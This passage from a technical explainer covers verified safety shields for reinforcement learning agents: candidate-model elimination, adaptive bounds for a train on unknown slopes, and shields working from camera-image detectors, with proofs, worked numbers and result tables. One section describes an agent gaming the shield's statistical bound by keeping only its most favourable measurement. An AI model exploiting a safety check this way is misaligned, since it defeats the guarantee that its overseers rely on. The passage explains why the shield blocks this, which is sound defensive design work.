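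| Permitted actions | Braking, accelerating | Braking |
| Predicted speed after braking for a second | 12 m/s | 16 m/s |
| Predicted distance left after braking for a second | 36 m | 34 m |

Braking is the only action that both models permit. If the car is then moving at 12 m/s, the agent discards the weak-brake model. The agent may now accelerate, because the car has 36 metres and the strong-brake model requires 25.25 metres for acceleration. If the weak-brake model were still in the set, the agent would have to keep braking, because that model requires 37.5 metres.

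If the car is travelling at 16 m/s instead, the agent discards the strong-brake model and keeps braking, and the car stops 2 metres before the obstacle. An agent that relied on the strong-brake model alone could have accelerated at the start. The car would then have been 31 metres from the obstacle at 22 m/s, and it would have needed 60.5 metres to stop on the wet road.

### Why the agent stays safe

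Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is safe if the set of candidate models contains an accurate one, even if the agent doesn't know which one it is. As before, an accurate model is a verified model whose plant covers what the environment does after permitted actions.

The accurate model's monitor is true after every step, so the agent never discards that model. Because the model stays in the set, the agent takes only actions that it permits, so its safety proof applies as if it were the only model.

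The starting state must satisfy the accurate model's `Init`. Nobody knows in advance which model is accurate, so in practice the starting state has to satisfy `Init` for every candidate. At 20 m/s, the car therefore has to start at least 50 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road.

The accurate model must also stay accurate. If the road is dry at first and then gets wet, the agent may already have discarded the weak-brake model, and the algorithm never restores it.

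### Actions that tell the models apart

In the example, accelerating reveals nothing about the brakes, because both models predict 22 m/s after a second. An agent that prefers accelerating might therefore keep both models for a long time. To address this, Fulton and Platzer describe an active version of the algorithm, which uses each model's predictions to find permitted actions that would rule out a candidate. A setting called the elimination rate determines how often the agent deliberately chooses such an action.

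The set of candidate models provably shrinks to the accurate model alone with probability 1 if a strong condition holds. In every state, for each wrong model, there must be an action that all models permit and that distinguishes that model from the accurate one. With two candidates and a 20% chance of a distinguishing action at each step, the probability that the wrong model remains in the set after 20 steps is about 1.2%.

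The car doesn't meet this condition. When it is stopped, braking leaves it in place in both models, and accelerating has the same effect in both. The agent can still learn about the brakes if it has room to speed up and then brake, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Without the condition, even an agent that rules out a model whenever it can may get stuck. Fulton and Platzer give a small counterexample:

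```
Init  =  t = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0
Ctrl  =  (x := 0)  ∪  (?(t = 0); x := 1)
Plant =  {x' = F, t' = 1}
Safe  =  x ≥ 0
```

The three candidates have `F = 0`, `F = 5` and `F = x`. The agent can set `x` to 0 at any time, but it can set `x` to 1 only at time zero. Suppose `F = 0` is correct and the agent starts by setting `x` to 0. Then `x` stays at 0, which rules out `F = 5` but not `F = x`. Setting `x` to 1 would have ruled out both, but the agent can no longer do that, and setting `x` to 0 again cannot distinguish `F = 0` from `F = x`.

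### Cruise control, a crosswalk and an aircraft

Fulton and Platzer compared model update learning with Justified Speculative Control on adaptive cruise control. In their simulator, an unknown factor `p` multiplies the relative acceleration, so `v' = p·a`. With `p = 0.5`, for example, the brakes are half as effective as expected. Each of the 1,000 training episodes lasted up to 100 steps and used a single random value of `p`. They created the candidate models by adding `p` to the equations and replacing it with specific values.

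Model update learning never crashed and collected substantially more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which crashed 204 times, or about once in every five episodes. But model update learning had candidates that included the factor `p`, while Justified Speculative Control relied on a single model, so the comparison mainly shows that it helps to have the right model in the set. The right model was also easy to identify in this task, since a constant `p` can be calculated from one exact measurement of how the speed changes. The published description gives neither the range of `p` nor the number of candidates.

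In another experiment, a car had to cross an intersection where another car was present and then deal with a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step into the road at some point along the crosswalk. The agent restored the full set of models when it moved from the intersection to the crosswalk. This is safe if every possible end state of the first task is a safe starting state for the second. Fulton and Platzer give no crash counts or baseline for this experiment, so it shows only that the method can handle a sequence of tasks.

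In both experiments they translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could have introduced errors that the proofs don't cover.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues isolates the benefit of ruling out a model more clearly. Their agent flies a plane and meets an intruder that either follows the ACAS X collision avoidance rules or may behave adversarially. The shield assumes an adversarial intruder until observations show that it is following the rules, after which it permits gentler manoeuvres. The results are averages over three training runs of 400,000 steps each:

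| Agent | Reward after training | Crashes during training | Crashes in 10,000 test steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 6.7 | 987 | 25 |
| Shield that always assumes the worst | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield that can identify the intruder | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

Permanent caution reduced the reward by about a third, and identifying the intruder recovered almost all of it without a crash.

### When no candidate is correct

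Suppose the road is icy and the car brakes at only 3 m/s². After one second of braking it is moving at 17 m/s, which contradicts both the strong-brake and the weak-brake model, so the agent discards both. The algorithm permits an action if all remaining models permit it, so with no models left it permits every action. The agent is then as unrestricted as it is under Justified Speculative Control after a mismatch. In their review of the same period, Fulton and Platzer suggest switching to an unverified model as a last resort.

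By then it may be too late to stop safely. At 20 m/s the car needed 66.7 metres to stop on the ice and had only 52. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback can correct a forbidden control decision, because software can replace it before it takes effect. When the physical behaviour departs from the model, their guarantee holds only if the fallback acts before the departure, but sensors detect it only afterwards. A brake test a kilometre from the obstacle would have revealed the ice while the car still had room to stop.

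The opposite error also leaves the agent with no candidate models. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the weak-brake controller is safe, but its model predicts a speed of 16 m/s after one second, when the actual speed is 14 m/s. The agent discards the model even though its only error is that it underestimates the braking.

One remedy is to add a candidate with `B = 6` and a disturbance of up to 2 m/s², which covers every braking rate from 4 to 8 m/s². But observations from a car with excellent brakes also fit this model, so the agent would never discard it and would always have to allow for weak brakes. Feng and colleagues avoid this by narrowing the range of braking rates as measurements come in.

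Model updates make it more likely that the set contains an accurate model. Fulton and Platzer therefore assume only that some sequence of updates leads from an initial model to the accurate one. However, designers can apply only finitely many updates and must anticipate the kind of error. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), all provably safe methods require a model that covers the safety-relevant dynamics.

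### When noise eliminates the accurate model

The safety theorem assumes exact observations. Suppose the road is wet and the controller checks the models after 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s. The weak-brake model predicts 19.6 m/s and the strong-brake model 19.2 m/s. If the speed sensor reads 0.4 m/s too low, the agent discards the weak-brake model, which is accurate, and keeps the strong-brake model. The predicted positions differ by only 2 centimetres, so the position sensor may not reveal the mistake.

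The car is now about 50 metres from the obstacle. According to the strong-brake model, the car needs 48.3 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop, so the agent may accelerate. On the wet road, it actually needs almost 79 metres.

Mitsch and Platzer derive monitors that allow for bounded sensor errors and disturbances, and prove that these monitors still guarantee safety. With this tolerance, the agent takes longer to rule out wrong models. If each speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, the measured change in speed may be off by 1 m/s, so the monitor has to accept any change within 1 m/s of the prediction. The car may then have to brake for half a second before the agent can be sure of ruling out the wrong model.

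If the errors have no strict bound, no fixed tolerance is completely reliable. Elimination is permanent, so even rare mistakes add up. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting the accurate model at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

### When the models permit no common action

Even if each model's controller always has a safe action, there may be no action that all the models permit. Suppose the designer knows that the car brakes at 4 m/s² but not which of two action codes applies the brakes. In one candidate model, code 0 applies them, and in the other, code 1 does. At 20 m/s and 52 metres from the obstacle, the car has to brake, so each model permits only its own braking code, and the agent has no action that both models permit.

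The safety theorem excludes such cases because Fulton and Platzer define a learning process as one in which a common action always exists. The designer must prove separately that one does. Every model still in the set has passed its monitor at each step, so its invariant still holds if the initial state satisfied its `Init`. The designer therefore only needs to prove that, for every combination of models that might remain, the models all permit some common action wherever all their invariants hold. This is easy for the two braking strengths, since both models always permit braking.

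For the unknown codes, the proof fails at 52 metres, but the agent could have learned earlier which code applies the brakes. With 100 metres left, both models permit both codes, so the agent can try either one and find out. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a planning method that looks ahead in this way for continuous sets of models. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and return the system to a safe set under all dynamics that the data haven't ruled out, which keeps the agent out of situations where the remaining models require incompatible actions.

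## A train on an unknown slope: safety limits that adjust to measurements

The slope of a real railway line changes continuously, so a finite list of candidate models is unlikely to contain the right one. Feng and colleagues instead write a single model with the slope as an unknown. The unknown slope appears in the plant, but the controller uses only bounds on it, such as "the slope adds at most 0.5 m/s² here". One safety proof covers every slope the bounds allow. As measurements tighten the bounds, the control envelope permits more actions, so Feng and colleagues call the resulting shield adaptive.

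### Unknown numbers

Their simplest example is a train that responds inaccurately to commands. When the agent commands an acceleration `u`, the train actually accelerates at `θu + φ`, where `θ` and `φ` are unknown constants. The plant uses this expression, but the controller may mention only a lower bound `θmin`, an upper bound `θmax` and an upper bound `φmax`. At full braking the train slows down by at least `θmin·B − φmax`, so the main part of the invariant is:

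```
x + v²/(2(θmin·B − φmax)) ≤ e
```

Suppose `B = 4`, `θmin = 0.8` and `φmax = 0.4`. In the worst case, the train brakes at 2.8 m/s², so it needs 161 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements raise `θmin` to 0.95 and lower `φmax` to 0.1, it needs 122 metres.

To estimate `θ`, the software compares two different commands. It divides the difference between the measured accelerations by the difference between the commands, and `φ` cancels out. (The published controller test uses `θmax` for every command. For a braking command the worst case is a weak response, so the test should use `θmin` there.)

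Tighter bounds must never turn a state that satisfies the invariant into one that doesn't. Otherwise, after a correct measurement, a train that was safe according to the old bounds could have no action that is guaranteed to be safe. The invariant above meets this requirement because raising `θmin` or lowering `φmax` can only shorten the stopping distance.

### A slope that changes along the track

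On a hilly line, the unknown is a function `f(x)`, the acceleration that the slope adds at position `x`. It is positive when the train goes downhill. The model assumes that `f(x)` stays between `−A` and a known limit `F`, which is smaller than `B`, and that `f` changes by at most `k` per metre. With `k = 0.0025`, for example, the slope's effect can change by at most 0.25 m/s² over 100 metres.

Before each control decision, the shield receives a number `fmax` that is at least as large as `f(x)` at the train's current position. This is a local bound, and it may become false as soon as the train moves. The invariant has to hold while the train moves, so it can't use `fmax`. The model therefore has an additional variable `y`, which stays above `f(x)` throughout the motion:

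```
Ctrl  =  y := min(y, fmax);
         ((a := −B)  ∪  (?Room; a := A))
Plant =  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a + f(x), y' = k·v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

The controller lowers `y` whenever `fmax` is a tighter bound. In the plant, `y` then grows at the rate `k·v`. The train covers `v` metres per second and the slope changes by at most `k` per metre, so `f(x)` can't exceed `y`. The function `f` appears only in the plant, so Lemma 3.1 still provides a monitor for the controller.

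The invariant calculates the stopping distance in two rounds. Write `stop(v, b)` for the stopping distance `v²/(2b)`:

```
v ≥ 0  ∧  y ≥ f(x)  ∧  x + stop(v, B − min(F, y + k·stop(v, B − F))) ≤ e
```

With `B = 4`, `F = 3`, `k = 0.0025`, `y = 0.5` and a speed of 30 m/s, a train on the steepest slope `F` allows would brake at only 1 m/s² and need 450 metres to stop. Over those 450 metres, however, `f` can rise to at most 0.5 + 1.125 = 1.625 m/s², so the train brakes at 2.375 m/s² or more and stops within 190 metres. Repeating the calculation with this shorter distance would give 149 metres, but Feng and colleagues refine the distance only once.

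`Room` checks that the invariant will still hold after a second of acceleration on the steepest permitted slope. With `A = 4` and `T = 1`, the train may accelerate if it has at least 435 metres left. Based on the global limit `F` alone, it would need 718 metres.

Braking needs no test, as in the level-track model, but the proof is harder. KeYmaera X can't replace the differential equation with its solution because `f` is unknown, so the proof compares rates of change. While the train brakes, `y` grows at rate `k·v`. The cautious stopping distance `stop(v, B − F)` shrinks by at least `v` metres per second, so `k` times this distance shrinks at least as fast as `y` grows. The worst slope the train might still meet therefore never gets steeper, and the estimated stopping point never moves forward.

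This was the hardest of the 32 proof obligations in the case studies. KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or after a trivial hint, and, according to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user can prove the rest in under an hour. Rechecking all the proofs takes about two minutes on a laptop.

### A bound from one noisy measurement

The shield still needs values for `fmax`. Suppose a sensor at position `xᵢ` returns `ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ`, where the noise `ηᵢ` follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation `σ`. Since `f` changes by at most `k` per metre, the slope at the current position satisfies:

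```
f(x)  ≤  ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ
```

Nobody knows `ηᵢ`, but it rarely exceeds a few standard deviations. Let `z` be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability `ε`. Replacing `ηᵢ` with `σz` gives a usable bound:

```
fmax  =  ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + σz
```

This bound can be false only if `ηᵢ` exceeds `σz`, which happens with probability `ε`. For `ε = 10⁻⁷`, `z` is about 5.2. With `σ = 0.5`, the allowance for noise is 2.6 m/s², so a measurement of 0.2 m/s² at the current position shows only that the slope adds at most 2.8 m/s², slightly below the global limit of 3 m/s².

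### Averaging several measurements

Averaging makes the noise smaller. Give each measurement a weight `λᵢ` of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. Every measurement satisfies the inequality above, so their weighted average does too. The averaged noise is again normal, with standard deviation `σ·√(Σλᵢ²)`, which leads to the bound:

```
fmax  =  Σ λᵢ·(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|)  +  √(Σλᵢ²)·σz
```

With `n` equal weights, the allowance for noise falls to `σz/√n`. But older measurements come from further back along the track, where the slope may have been different. Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and measures once a second, with `k`, `σ` and `ε` as before. The table shows how much it has to add to the average measurement, in m/s²:

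| Latest measurements combined | For distance | For noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.42 |

Here it's best to combine about eleven measurements. On a more even track or with a noisier sensor, the train should combine more.

Feng and colleagues provide a small language for describing such calculations. The designer writes an inference strategy, a list of permitted ways to obtain each bound. The strategy for the slope has three entries:

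- Use the global limit `F`.
- Take an earlier local bound and add `k` times the distance travelled since.
- Combine measurements with the formula above.

The shield keeps the tightest result. Only the last entry has a risk of error. The user must prove a dL formula for each entry. None of these formulas involves probabilities, because a general theorem about the language covers the statistics.

A separate inference policy determines when to combine measurements, which weights to use and how large `ε` should be. It can be a fixed rule or a neural network trained alongside the agent. A bad inference policy gives loose bounds and slows the train, but it can't invalidate the safety guarantee.

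### Why the agent may not see the measurements

The calculation assumes that the choice of weights doesn't depend on the noise. An agent that earns more reward with a lower bound has a reason to violate this assumption. Suppose it takes 20 measurements at the same place, keeps only the lowest and calculates a bound with `ε = 0.01`. The bound is false if any of the 20 noise values exceeds the allowance, so the chance of a false bound is about 18% instead of 1%.

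The shield therefore hides the measured values from the inference policy, though the policy may know where and when the sensor took a measurement. Feng and colleagues compare the forbidden behaviour to p-hacking, where researchers run many analyses and report only the most favourable one.

The shield deletes each measurement after the control cycle that uses it, because the agent could otherwise infer something about the hidden value and use the measurement again. Suppose one measurement is far too low. It produces a low bound, so the monitor permits the train to accelerate where it would otherwise have had to brake. The agent could then infer from the higher speed that the measurement was low, and give it a large weight in a later cycle. The shield keeps the resulting bound, which the train can carry forward by adding `k` times the distance.

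### The safety budget and Theorem 4.4

Each bound calculated from measurements has some chance `ε` of being false, and these chances add up over a long run. The designer sets a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure they will accept. Each calculation subtracts its `ε` from the budget, even if the new bound is no tighter than the old one. If the remaining budget is smaller than `ε`, the shield skips the calculation. Once the budget is gone, the shield keeps its existing bounds but can't use new measurements to update them.

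By Theorem 4.4, if the environment is compatible with the model and the starting state satisfies the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant, then every state in the run is safe with probability at least `1 − ε`, where `ε` is now the whole budget. This holds for any agent and any length of run. As long as all bounds are true, safety follows by the same induction as for the train on level track. The chance that a bound becomes false in a given cycle is at most the part of the budget that the shield uses in that cycle, and these parts never add up to more than `ε`.

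When the model has unknowns, compatibility requires that the transitions match, that the real slope respects the limits `F` and `k`, and that the sensor noise is independent and has the declared distribution.

If the agent trains on a single track, one budget covers all of training. But an agent meant to handle unfamiliar tracks has to train on a different track in each episode. The shield's bounds for one track don't apply to the next, so both the bounds and the budget start over each episode. The failure probability for all of training is at most the budget per episode times the number of episodes. With `10⁻⁷` per episode and 10,000 episodes, it is at most 0.001.

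A shield that changes as it learns could also disturb the agent's training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under a shield only if its corrections don't change over time. Feng and colleagues include the bounds, the remaining budget and a record of the available measurements in the state, so the shielded environment is still a Markov decision process. In their experiments, however, the neural networks receive only a summary of this state, which includes the number of available measurements but not the full record.

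### Four case studies

All experiments use soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their long-term reward, including a bonus for varied behaviour. Feng and colleagues trained each agent three times with different random seeds and report averages. They compared an agent using the adaptive shield with one using no shield and one using a shield whose bounds never change. The other two agents also received the estimated bounds as inputs, so all three had similar information.

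Neither shield allowed a single crash in training or testing. The table gives the returns of all three agents and the crashes without a shield:

| Case | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield | Training crashes without shield | Crashes without shield in 10,000 test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varying tracks, uneven slope, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
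| Train on varying tracks, even slope, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

The train runs on one track. It starts at 30 m/s, 1,000 metres from a station, and has to stop within the last 100 metres. It earns 10 points for success and loses 0.05 points per second, so the returns correspond to journeys of roughly 34 seconds without a shield, 60 with the adaptive shield and 90 with the fixed one. Training lasted 80,000 steps, compared with 400,000 in the other cases.

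The noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the formula for normal noise doesn't apply and the shield uses a general inequality instead. Hoeffding's inequality, which relies on the noise having a limited range, gave the return of 7.0. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gave 5.4, no better than the fixed shield.

The budget explains the difference. The shield combines 20 measurements at a time, and if it does so every 20 steps, it initially uses about `2.5 × 10⁻⁷` each time out of a total budget of 0.001. At that level, Hoeffding's inequality requires an allowance of about 0.37 m/s², and Chebyshev's requires about 77 m/s², which is useless when the global limit is 3. But the noise can never exceed 0.3 m/s², so an allowance of 0.3 would have been tighter than either and used none of the budget.

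Each episode has a different stretch of hills, and the agent also learns an inference policy. No fixed rule for combining measurements worked well both on uneven track with an accurate sensor and on even track with a noisy one. Combining them at every step gave returns of 9.6 on the uneven track and 6.4 on the even track, while combining them every 20 steps gave 8.5 and 8.7. The learned policy reached 9.1 on both.

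Feng and colleagues write that it matched the best fixed rule in each setting, but it was half a point behind on the uneven track. The returns don't show how fast the trains were, because the rewards also include 0.1 points per step while some budget is left, which is twice the penalty for each second of delay.

A robot has to find a bridge across a river at night. The bridge's unknown position appears in the safety condition, not in the plant. The robot may cross only at a point that lies on the bridge for every bridge position within the current bounds. The bridge extends 1 metre to either side of its centre, so if the robot knows the centre to within 0.4 metres, it may cross anywhere within 0.6 metres of its estimate.

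The robot can locate the bridge only when its lamp is on and it is within 5 metres, and using the lamp reduces its reward. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never cross, so it lost 0.1 points in each of the 50 steps, which gives the return of −5.0.

**Avoiding an intruder.** In the ACAS X experiment from the previous section, a radio call after 5 seconds and an analysis of the intruder's flight path after 10 can provide independent evidence that the intruder follows the rules. Each wrongly clears an adversarial aircraft with probability `10⁻⁴`, far above the budget of `10⁻⁷` per episode. The shield therefore requires both, which lowers the probability of a wrong clearance to `10⁻⁸`.

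The adaptive shield reached a return of 6.0, against 4.5 for the fixed shield. Most of the gain seems to come from measuring the intruder's altitude and vertical speed. Identifying the intruder probably mattered less, because with a budget of `10⁻⁹` per episode, even two pieces of evidence aren't enough to identify it. Feng and colleagues give two different values for the required vertical separation, 500 and 200 metres, so it's unclear what counted as a crash.

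The shields added between 2.5% and 14.3% to training time, with unoptimised Python code.

### Larger budgets

Feng and colleagues also varied the budget. The effect was clearest for the train on even track with a noisy sensor:

| Budget per episode | Return | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 124 | 0.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
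| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |

The 124 crashes don't contradict the theorem, because a budget of 0.1 allows up to 10% of episodes to end in a crash. Training consisted of at least 4,000 episodes, so at most about 3% did. But the agent had fewer crashes without a shield (94) in this setting. With the shield, it may have learned to rely on the shield to stop it.

Reducing the budget `ε` from 0.1 to `10⁻³` lowered return by less than a point and eliminated almost all crashes. The allowance for noise grows slowly as `ε` shrinks, from 1.3 standard deviations at 0.1 to 3.1 at `10⁻³` and 5.2 at `10⁻⁷`, so strict budgets reduce return only a little.

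In the other cases, a large budget caused almost no crashes. On the uneven track, the sensor's standard deviation was only 0.001 m/s², so a false bound is typically wrong by a few thousandths of a metre per second squared, which makes little difference to the stopping distance. On the single track, there were no crashes even with a budget of 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The allowance for noise at that budget was still about 0.27 m/s², close to the sensor's largest possible error.

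### What the absence of crashes shows

Zero crashes are good evidence that the software works as intended. A wrong sign in the monitor or a swapped action code would probably have caused crashes, because agents without a shield crashed about a hundred times or more per training run. The comparison with the fixed shield also shows that measurements make a verified controller much more useful.

The experiments can't confirm the failure probability. The three training runs with the intruder comprised 30,000 episodes. If none of these episodes contains a crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 10,000 episodes. The failure budget is one in ten million, and only the proof supports a rate that low.

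The experiments also don't test whether the model's assumptions are realistic, because Feng and colleagues wrote the simulators to satisfy them. The tracks are sine curves whose steepness stays within `F` and `k`, and the sensor noise has exactly the distribution the shield is designed for.

There was also room for small errors. The published height of the hills on the single track is 0.22 metres, which would make the line practically flat. The limits on the slope fit much better if the unit is kilometres, but even then `F` and `k` are about 70% higher than the track requires.

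A real slope sensor might have a constant error as well as random noise, and the model doesn't account for the constant error. If the shield averages 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and uses `ε = 10⁻⁷`, its allowance for noise is 0.52 m/s². If the sensor always reads 0.6 m/s² too low, the average is too low by about that much, and on a constant slope the bound is false almost 80% of the time. Taking more measurements makes this worse, because it shrinks the allowance without reducing the constant error.

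The guarantee also assumes that the shield receives the train's exact position and speed. With exact speeds, it would hardly need a slope sensor, because it could calculate the average slope over the last second from the change in speed. At 30 m/s and `k = 0.0025`, that average would be within about 0.08 m/s² of the current slope. On a real train, the speed readings would be noisy too, and this model doesn't include the safety margins that the shield would need to allow for that noise.

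Other adaptive shields rely less on an expert-written model. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that learns the hidden physics from previously recorded data and blocks actions when its predictions are too uncertain. It reduced but did not eliminate safety violations in simulated tasks that differed from the training data. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) start with an approximate model and make the shield more cautious wherever the robot's behavior differs from the model's predictions. They tested it on a physical Turtlebot 2 robot, which learned with minimal human intervention.

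## Learning from camera images when the proof is about positions and speeds

Most of the shields so far receive positions and speeds as numbers, often straight from the simulator. A camera produces pixels, and no simple formula turns them into the distance to an obstacle. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) use a trained neural network as the state mapping. Their method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), lets an agent learn from images while a dL monitor checks its actions.

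### From pixels to positions

The network is an object detector that detects only objects that matter for safety, such as the agent and the obstacles, and returns the type and centre of each. VSRL gets speed and heading from separate sensors.

Training a detector usually takes many labelled images. Hunt and colleagues started with one picture of each safety-relevant object and one picture of the background. Their software pastes the objects onto the background at random positions and angles, so it can produce any number of correctly labelled training images.

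The 2020 preprint of *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* describes the detector in more detail. The detector divides the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels. For each cell and type of object, it calculates the probability that an object's centre lies in that cell. It reports an object wherever this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher probability. Two further outputs give the object's position within the cell.

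One picture per object is enough here because the test environments use simple graphics, in which every obstacle looks like its picture. Detectors of this type also work on photographs, but a detector given only one picture of a pedestrian would be unlikely to recognize the variety of real pedestrians.

### Filtering actions without hiding the image

VSRL wraps the environment much as the train's shield does, except that it replaces a rejected action with a random permitted one instead of a fixed fallback. Only the monitor depends on the detector. The policy network still receives the whole image, so it can learn from objects that nobody has labelled. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Atari game Road Runner. Its system, FOSSIL, preceded VSRL and finds objects by comparing the image with stored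 templates. The monitor needs the positions of the road runner, the coyote and the cars. Bird seed earns points but does not affect safety, so FOSSIL needs no template for it.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the wrapped environment earns as much reward as the best policy that proposes only permitted actions. For example, a policy might give probability 0.6 to a forbidden acceleration, 0.3 to coasting and 0.1 to braking. The shield splits the 0.6 evenly between the two permitted actions, so the agent coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. A policy that proposed only coasting and braking, with those probabilities, would behave identically and earn the same reward, because VSRL calculates rewards from the action the agent carries out.

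According to the preprint, the shield chooses the substitute at random because always using the same one would give the agent no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. Both actions would have the same effect, so the agent couldn't tell them apart. Random substitutes make the outcome less predictable, which probably teaches the agent to avoid forbidden actions. Fulton and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for each rejected proposal in FOSSIL, but this lowered its performance and didn't steer it away from unsafe states.

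### Four environments

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL in four simulated environments:

- **XO.** The agent collects Xs and has to avoid Os.
- **Cruise control.** A car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding.** A robot has to reach a goal without touching any obstacles.
- **Pointmesses.** A robot earns reward for cleaning up messes. If it hits an obstacle, new messes appear in its place, so it could earn more by crashing and then cleaning up.

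The baseline was PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network policy in small steps. VSRL used the same algorithm with the shield added. The results are medians over at least four training runs:

| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
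| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The shield prevented every unsafe action, and in cruise control it nearly doubled the reward. The gain in XO is less certain because both agents scored 10.5 in the preprint.

Both agents struggled to learn the task in the last two environments. Pointmesses was meant to show that VSRL avoids crashing even when crashing earns reward. But PPO crashed and earned no more reward than VSRL, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the shield affects an agent that has learned to exploit crashes.

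Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL only with an unshielded agent. A comparison with a shield that used the exact positions would have shown how much the detector's errors reduced the reward.

### What the safety theorem covers

As with the train, the safety argument assumes that the starting states are safe, that the agent always has a permitted action, and that the model covers the agent's actions and their effects. It also assumes that every detected position is within `ε` of the true one. The preprint called all these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". The published version calls the assumption about `ε` strong, because nobody has a method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound. Hunt and colleagues add that there is no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail.

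Their Theorem 1 uses the same induction as the proof for the wrapped train, but it applies to *detected* positions. If the first detected state satisfies `Init`, and the model has a run from each detected state to the next, then every detected state is safe. For the real robot to be safe too, the detected distance to an obstacle must be larger than the possible error.

The condition on runs is a bigger problem. Suppose a parked car is 30 metres away, and the detector places it at 30.2 metres in one image and 29.9 metres in the next. Both errors are small, but parked cars don't move in the model, so the plant has no run between these two states and the theorem doesn't apply. A constant error of 0.2 metres wouldn't cause this problem. To cover errors that vary from image to image, the proof has to be about the true positions and treat the detected positions as separate variables.

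### How large the margin must be

Take a car that accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 4 m/s² and makes one decision per second. At 10 m/s, it needs 29 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop. The detector may misplace each object by up to half a metre.

Suppose the true gap to an obstacle is 28.6 metres. The detector places the car half a metre too far back and the obstacle half a metre too far ahead, so it reports 29.6 metres. The monitor can subtract a margin from this number before it checks whether the car may accelerate:

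| Margin | Gap after subtracting it | Monitor permits | Where the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 m | Accelerating | 0.4 m past the obstacle |
| 0.5 m | 29.1 m | Accelerating | 0.4 m past the obstacle |
| 1 m | 28.6 m | Only braking | 16.1 m before the obstacle |

The margin must be twice the error per object, because both positions can be wrong in opposite directions. Hunt and colleagues' own example uses a margin of `ε` for a perception error of `ε/2`, which works if the error applies to each object. But their general assumption allows an error of `ε` per object, which would require a margin of `2ε`. (The example also has the sign of the distance reversed, and its test for gentle braking has the same flaw as the one for the train.)

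A margin of 1 metre is enough for any number of decisions, provided that full braking is always allowed without a test. The argument is the same as for the train. The errors don't accumulate, because each decision uses a new image.

Errors in speed matter even more. If the car is travelling at 10.5 m/s when the sensor reads 10, it needs 31 metres instead of 29. Speed calculated from images would be far less accurate. If two images are taken a tenth of a second apart and their position estimates are off by half a metre in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by 10 m/s.

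dL proofs can include such errors from the start. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) does this for robots with imprecise sensors and motors, including robots among moving obstacles.

### Monitors for values that no sensor shows exactly

A margin protects the car only while the errors stay within their bound and the car moves as the model describes. Mitsch and Platzer derive model monitors that check this during a run, for systems whose true state is hidden. If the sensor error is at most `Δ`, the monitor checks whether the model can get from some true value within `Δ` of the old reading to some true value within `Δ` of the new one. It handles unknown disturbances the same way, for example by checking whether some amount of wheel slip within the allowed range would explain the car's change in speed.

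The true value may differ from the one that explains the readings, so Mitsch and Platzer's safety theorem also requires the invariant to hold for every value within `Δ` of the reading. It requires every control cycle to preserve this condition.

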